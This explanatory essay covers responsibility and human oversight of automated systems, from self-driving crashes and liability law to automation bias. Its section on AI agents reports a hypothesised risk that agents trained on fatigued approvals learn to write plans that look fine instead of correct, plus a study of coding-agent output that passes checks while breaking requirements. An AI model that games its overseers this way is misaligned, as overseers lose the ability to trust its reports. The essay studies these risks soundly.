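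Public debate has mostly been about the more dramatic question of whom a car should save when it can't save everyone. In the Moral Machine, an online survey published in *Nature* in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. They collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between countries, and the preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and China.

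Germany had already rejected part of this approach. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry ruled out choosing between victims based on age, sex or other personal features, and a 2021 law made that ban binding. The commission accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but said that no rule could settle true dilemmas in advance. It also said that governments should license automated driving only if it promised to do less harm than human drivers. Waymo's record on city streets probably meets that standard.

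A survey showing that people prefer to save the young does not justify programming a car to steer toward the old. The commission's position is better on this point. It is also easier to apply, because a car cannot reliably detect a person's age in the half-second before a crash.

Many philosophers and engineers think these dilemmas misdescribe driving. The survey tells people exactly who will die, while a real car can only estimate probabilities. A car that can still choose whom to hit can usually brake, and braking is nearly always the best option. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that the important ethical questions arise in mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing when the view is poor.

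Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the survey, answered in 2019 with the example of bull bars, the metal bars that some drivers fit to the front of their cars. The bars protect the people inside and make crashes deadlier for pedestrians. Over thousands of crashes they change who dies, even though no single crash presents anyone with a dilemma. Software can have the same effect, because it sets how much room a car leaves on each side when it overtakes a cyclist while a lorry approaches. Moving the car a few inches towards the cyclist shifts some of the risk from the passenger to the cyclist.

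This reply defends the ethical problem but not the survey, because asking people whether a car should run over a doctor or a dog doesn't show how much room it should leave a cyclist. Companies now make most of these choices, and regulators tend to examine them after something has gone wrong. Regulators could instead require each company to publish how its cars behave in common situations, including how fast they pass a school at drop-off time and how much room they leave when passing a bicycle. Residents could then debate those numbers, as the physicists at the collider debate their thresholds.

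## Who is accountable when a machine decides wrongly?

Someone injured by a driverless car will probably want money and an explanation, and may want someone to blame, however good the car's safety record is. Since 2004 several philosophers have argued that when a machine learns its own behaviour, there may be nobody to blame for the harm it does. The first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, the problem was different, because most of the blame fell on the person sitting in the car. Courts and legislatures have concentrated on the easier question of who should pay.

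### The responsibility gap

People already have a rough rule for machines that don't learn, as Matthias pointed out in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. In both cases responsibility follows control, since users know what a candle normally does and only the maker can prevent explosions. Learning machines break this rule, according to an argument that runs roughly like this:

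1. It is fair to blame people for harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict or control.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. So for some harms, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. An expert also cannot always check the results. A system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist would be pointless if it needed one to supervise it.

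Matthias accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, society bears the loss. He worried that such cases would become common because he thought most people would not give up learning machines.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose its own targets, and the commander who sent it did not choose this one. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to answer for wrongful deaths, so he drew the stricter conclusion that armies should not use such weapons.

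Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of technology, described a different problem in the 1990s, which she called "many hands". One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. So many people had contributed to the machine's faults, and to the failure to catch them, that it was hard to hold any one of them responsible. Knight Capital's 45-minute loss also fits this description, since it resulted from mistakes by several people over several years. Each of these people had control over their own part. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes, the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when it fails.

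### Replies to the argument

Johannes Himmelreich and Sven Nyholm reject the claim that people lack control over autonomous machines. Himmelreich argues that a commander who decides whether to send an autonomous weapon can control whether it does harm, even without controlling each of its choices. Nyholm describes such machines as supervised by people who set their goals and can stop or change them. Those people should therefore be held responsible. Similarly, an owner can be responsible for letting an aggressive dog loose in a playground without choosing whom it bites.

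This reply works better than Matthias allowed, because a company that cannot foresee a particular error can often foresee how many errors to expect. Suppose software makes a million decisions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful mistake. On average it will make 10 such mistakes, and if they are independent, the chance of none at all is:

(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000

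Matthias dismissed such statistics in a footnote because an average guarantees nothing about a single case. That is true, but whoever decides that 10 injuries are acceptable has made a choice that other people can fairly judge. The gap remains only where a company tested honestly, took a reasonable risk and was unlucky. Nobody may deserve blame then, but that also happens without autonomous machines, as when a careful driver's well-maintained tyre bursts.

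Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is four separate problems. People may be unable to find anyone who deserves blame, the problem Matthias described. Those who use a system may be unable to explain their own decisions to the people affected. Citizens may be unable to get an explanation from a public agency. And engineers may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or care enough about it. An agency that can't explain why it refused someone a benefit needs software it can explain, while an engineer who has never considered pedestrians needs training and clear duties. This reply doesn't refute the argument about blame, but it makes that argument much less important, because neither remedy requires finding a culprit.

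Daniel Tigard went further in the same year and denied that there is a gap. He argued that some of the practices involved in holding someone responsible can extend to machines. Engineers can investigate why a system behaved badly, correct it and restrict what it does. But retraining the robot dog is a repair, and the child's parents would be right not to accept it as an apology or a punishment. Tigard's account shows that people can respond sensibly to a machine's bad behavior, but it doesn't give them anyone to blame.

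Many people want someone anyway. In 2016 John Danaher called this the "retribution gap". When a machine does serious harm, people may still feel a strong desire to punish, even though the machine is not a fit target and its makers may not deserve punishment. Danaher warned that this could lead people to find scapegoats or lose trust in the law. (Anyone who thinks that punishing people because they deserve it is a bad idea might welcome the gap.)

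### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described how misplaced blame for a failure tends to fall on a person who had limited control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. News reports focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

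The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder test of Elish's idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, as a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software approached at about 44 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

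The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but kept changing its mind about what she was. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her to be | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
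| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, with room to steer round |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path, with a collision imminent |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

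When the software finally detected the emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had designed because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when it began. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the software would only slow the car gently and sound an alarm, which it did 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

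A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. At that point the car was travelling at 63.4 feet a second, and tests showed that it could slow by about 29.6 feet per second every second on that road. Its stopping distance was therefore:

v² / 2a = 63.4² / (2 × 29.6) ≈ 68 feet

The car was about 73 feet from Herzberg. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so it would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

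The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not handle commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

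### What Vasquez did

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving. About six seconds before the crash she looked down again and did not look up for five seconds. Her phone records showed that a television show was streaming throughout the trip.

The backup driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted her. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while a show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, and that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

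But Uber had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous. The previous autumn, it had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed the operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though the checks it did make had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

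The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. The NTSB does not assign blame, though "probable cause" can easily sound like a verdict, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits over damages.

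### Who answered for it

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and nobody else faced charges. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, saying a crash was a matter of time once the company had put her in the car without a second employee.

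Herzberg's death looks much more like a problem of many hands than the kind of responsibility gap Matthias had in mind. No engineer chose to have the software mistake her for a vehicle, but people at Uber did choose to have it discard an object's earlier positions, ignore jaywalking and delay braking, and they chose to switch off Volvo's system. They could have foreseen the danger, since Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and operators reported meeting them routinely.

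The Uber case is only partly a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez could have prevented the death by doing her job. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had a warning in its own records. Sources also disagree about what the job required. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, describes the car as in theory level 2 on the SAE scale, where the driver must watch constantly, and argues that Vasquez acted as though it were level 3. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies it as level 3, where a driver may look away until the car asks for help. Uber's rules required constant attention, which supports Chesterman's classification, but they don't explain why the only person convicted was the one with the least power over how the system worked.

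### How much responsibility do overseers feel?

A person can also be in the loop but have almost no choice. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as a broken camera. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Some participants had all six available, while for the others an AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe and left four, two or one.

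In the first nine emergencies, the AI left the right answer available. The researchers rigged the tenth so that the drone crashed whatever participants chose, then asked them how responsible they felt.

People who had only one option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt less knowledgeable and less like a cause of the crash, although they had made faster and more accurate decisions in the earlier rounds. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Participants could always reject the AI's suggestions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

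The groups did not differ significantly in how much responsibility they assigned to the developer. The abstract reports no change in the responsibility people assigned to the AI, but the detailed results include a significant difference between those with one option and those with six.

The participants were not trained overseers and the drone could not hurt anyone, so the result may not carry over to real workplaces. It also concerns how responsible people felt, not how much others would blame them. That difference could harm an employee who clicks the only available button. The employee may reasonably feel like a bystander, but the company has a record that a human approved the decision. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could make this worse by adding a fake choice, which would make the overseer feel responsible without giving them any real control.

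### Making someone pay

In an ordinary car accident, the injured person usually has to show that someone was negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes explain this with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a safety check costs $1 million a year and would prevent a one-in-five chance each year of a death for which a court would award $10 million. P × L is $2 million, which is more than B, so a company that skips the check is negligent.

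Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. In this example, it would expect to pay $2 million a year without the check, so it has a reason to buy the check even if no court examines its conduct. If the check cost $3 million, the company would save money by skipping it and compensating the victims, and the payments would not imply that it had done anything wrong. Strict liability can therefore compensate people even when there is a responsibility gap.

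Product liability is strict in principle, but the injured person must normally prove that the product was defective. That is difficult when the product is software whose workings only the company can inspect. A revised EU directive makes this easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can be liable for faults that arise later through updates or continued learning under its control.

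The directive leaves some gaps. A company can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The maker of Matthias's galloping robot dog might use this defence. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help OQ, who was refused a loan because of her low credit score.

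Britain has done more to protect the person in the driver's seat. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each approved self-driving car must have a company that answers for how it drives, and the company commits a crime if it misleads regulators about safety. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must respond if the car signals them to take over. This immunity would not have covered Vasquez, because a test car that needs someone to monitor it is not self-driving under the Act. The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Under an earlier law, insurers pay people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

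In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because state rules allowed tickets only for human drivers. Since July 2026, officers have been able to send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must forward to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the department can use it when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit. The notice is probably more useful than a fine, since a few hundred dollars means little to Waymo and a restriction can affect its whole fleet.

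### Benavides v. Tesla

The most prominent American verdict on shared control concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, and was supposed to be watching the road, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

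McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had overstated what Autopilot could do and allowed drivers to use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee mostly responsible and put Tesla's share at 33% (CBT News, *Judge rejects Tesla’s appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*). Tesla's share of the compensation, set at about $129 million, was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million.

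Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would "chill innovation" and harm road safety. Other carmakers were also worried, Fortune (2025) reported. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

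Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This doesn't follow, because a company can cause a third of the harm and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation separately argues that Tesla did not behave that badly.

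The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict against Tesla or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million.

In both the Tesla and Uber cases, a company relied on a person to pay attention, and that person was looking at or for a phone. The Miami jury could publicly divide responsibility between McGee and Tesla, but because of the settlement in Arizona, no civil jury weighed Uber's decisions against Vasquez's.

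### Is compensation enough?

Accountability includes a duty to explain, which a company does not fulfil just by paying compensation. Research on medical accidents suggests that explanations matter a great deal to the people harmed. In a 1994 survey in *The Lancet*, Charles Vincent and colleagues questioned 227 patients and relatives who were suing over medical care in England. Many wanted money, but they also wanted an explanation, an admission of fault and some assurance that the same thing would not happen to anyone else.

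Since 1974, a public fund in New Zealand has paid people injured in accidents regardless of who was at fault, and in return they mostly cannot sue for compensation. The fund pays quickly and covers far more people than lawsuits would, but it gave injured patients no good way to get answers from their doctors. After a scandal over the treatment of women with cervical abnormalities at a hospital in Auckland, Parliament created a commissioner in 1994 to investigate patients' complaints. A similar fund for injuries caused by AI would probably need its own investigator.

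Lawsuits can force companies to explain themselves, but only if someone can afford to continue the case. In the Benavides case, Tesla had said it could not find important data from the car's computer. The plaintiffs' expert recovered the data, and Tesla said its failure to produce it had been an honest mistake. A family that accepted an early settlement might never have seen that data.

The NTSB published the fullest account of Herzberg's death, but it could not punish Uber or award anyone money. Uber also commissioned its own reviews. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had put a second employee back in each car, turned Volvo's emergency braking back on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Vasquez pleaded guilty more than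 four years after Uber made those changes.

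## Can human overseers catch a machine's mistakes?

Uber's main safeguard against its own software's mistakes was a person who could take over, and most organisations that delegate decisions to machines similarly rely on a person to check what the machine proposes or does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. A person can correct a machine's bad decisions, but in practice people miss many of its errors and also overrule it when it is right, so their checks can make decisions worse.

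### What a reviewer adds

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 40% of the errors, and wrongly reverses 2% of the correct decisions:

errors removed = 100 × 0.40 = 40

errors added = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

The number of wrong decisions rises from 100 a day to 258. Even a reviewer who caught every error would leave 198, because there are 99 correct decisions for each wrong one. (At a minute per decision, the work would also take about 21 people on eight-hour shifts.)

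Review reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > f × (1 − e)

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of a machine's errors but also reverses 2% of its correct decisions. The review reduces the total number of errors only if the machine is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time. With a more accurate machine, the same reviewer would introduce more errors than they corrected.

This reviewer adds about five errors for each one they remove, which is still worthwhile if the removed errors are more than five times as harmful as the added ones. That could easily be true if the removed errors are missed tumours and the added ones are needless follow-up scans.

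### Why people miss errors

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the checker's job gets harder as the machine gets better. In the industrial plants and flight decks she wrote about, designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to take over when something has gone wrong, which needs more skill than usual, after months of watching and hardly any practice. Operators also need time to understand what a plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

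Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation of operators would lack them. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job.

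Bainbridge also argued that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She cited research from the 1940s by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the normal distance. They missed roughly 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. Attention faded quickly, but these results don't show that the task is "impossible", as Bainbridge called it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

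Bainbridge's most serious objection was that companies install a computer because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are correct. This is a problem when the operator's own judgement is the only check available, but less of one when checking a decision is easier than making it. For example, someone who couldn't work out a delivery schedule for 50 lorries can still see when one sends two lorries to the same address.

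Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%, and the effect also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners. In one simulated baggage task, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when half did. Mind wandering may be part of the explanation, and a study of 60 people concluded that it was the main reason they missed rare targets (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

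People who rarely find anything also become more likely to say that nothing is there, which usually reduces false alarms. Reviewers of a very accurate machine might therefore reverse fewer than 2% of its correct decisions. In the example, however, the review would do harm until that figure fell to about 0.4%.

### Following a machine that is wrong

A machine's advice, like tiredness and boredom, can stop people from looking for mistakes. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes a classic test of it. In a simplified flight simulator, 80 students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computerised aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The researchers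 told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | No instructions |
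| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, even though they guessed on average that it was only about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. Evidently, people don't always check a machine even when they expect it to make mistakes.

The students did better with the aid than without it. But the aid was right about 88 events, so a machine that carried out its own instructions would have scored 88. Adding a person raised that score by less than one point, because the students corrected between five and six of the aid's errors but failed to respond correctly to about five events that it got right.

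The participants were students who were also busy with a joystick task, but later studies found similar problems among professionals. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with what they thought was an AI system. Their accuracy was about 80% when its suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms for which the suggestion was wrong.

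Better machines can make human reviewers less careful. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI system read CVs less carefully than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one, and made worse choices. A company that improves its software therefore cannot assume its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

Adding a second person does not necessarily help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and follow wrong instructions. People trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many events.

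### Overriding a machine that is right

Judges who use risk scores can reject them, so their decisions show what happens when people disagree with a machine. In a 2023 working paper, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in one US court system who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to dramatic details.

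Overrides can also be unfair. The economist Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override lenient recommendations for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

But algorithms do not always make better decisions than people. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw the risk score. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Automatically following the score's recommendations would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge, mainly because it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people. A right to override is therefore useful when the algorithm is poor or the person has information it lacks, but harmful in many other cases.

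A much larger body of evidence compares people working with AI against each working alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that, despite this average, people and AI together usually beat either one alone when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. The overall loss also disappeared in studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that people were learning to work with AI.

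Newer evidence does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so some of the data may be wrong. The results also varied greatly between experiments.

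Many of these experiments involved people using AI as an assistant, which is not quite the same as overseeing it. They also set a high standard, since an organisation can choose the better of the person and the AI only if it has tested each alone. But they suggest that better results from a person with AI than from a person alone are a poor reason to keep a person in the loop. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain this.

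Governments have mostly assumed that oversight works. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people could not do what most of the policies expected, and that the policies therefore made flawed algorithms look acceptable. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This is reasonable because agencies can test their reviewers on past cases whose correct answers they know.

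### Watching AI agents

An AI agent is harder to check than a risk score because it chooses and takes many actions, and may ask its user to approve them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users who face repeated requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. The agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

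They also argue that using agents wears away the skills people need to oversee them, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their evidence comes from people's own reports and from studies of other kinds of AI, such as chatbots for writing essays. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues gives a more direct example from four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found a growth called an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

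Users' fatigue could also affect the agents. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to skim rather than correct. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but have not shown it happening.

People may well adapt to agents to some extent, but the best experiment so far suggests that they will not do so just by using agents more. One objection is that people adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts.

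For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

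Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a manager could not have found the bad code by asking reviewers how sure they were.

Laziness does not explain most of the failures. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Participants could have exposed the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, but they had to think of that test themselves. In five tasks, participants produced a result that revealed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

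A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this result is tentative.

The tasks were short, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. On the other hand, one task in three contained a silent defect. Such defects are far rarer in a good agent's work, and the research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would therefore be more likely to miss them.

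Participants who took passed checks as proof also illustrate a general problem with adding safeguards. Wang and colleagues express it as a formula:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose automatic tests miss 10% of defects and a human reviewer misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2% of defects get past both. But if the reviewer relaxes whenever the tests pass, and so misses 90% of the defects that the tests miss, 9% get past both. The reviewer then adds very little to the tests, even if they still miss only 20% of defects overall.

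### When the machine should have priority

Always siding with the person when a person and a machine disagree can be the wrong rule, and a collision over southern Germany shows why. Many people would still insist on that rule even if they accepted the points above.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were at the same altitude on crossing paths near the town of Überlingen. The air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. He noticed the danger late and instructed the Russian crew to descend. Both planes carried a collision warning system known as TCAS, whose units coordinate by radio so that one plane climbs and the other descends. Seven seconds after the controller's instruction, TCAS commanded the Russian jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend.

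The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

The controller could not see the TCAS commands and did not know that his instruction contradicted one of them. Maintenance work had also disabled part of his warning system and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens but could not reach him. German investigators found that the international rules for pilots facing such a conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had almost caused a collision between two Japanese airliners the year before.

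In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets these rules, clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. This is a better rule than human priority because TCAS reacts faster than a controller and coordinates both planes. TCAS also works only if both crews obey it. Had both crews followed it that night, one plane would have climbed and the other descended.

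As with trading halts, people still made the most important decision by writing the rule in advance, using the evidence from two incidents.

### What makes oversight work

Sometimes, though, people need to overrule the machine. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX led software known as MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew used switches to cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, and landed safely. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and did not use those switches, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

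Both crews had the power to intervene, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so neither could learn what the software did. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers need both the power to intervene and enough understanding to recognise when they should.

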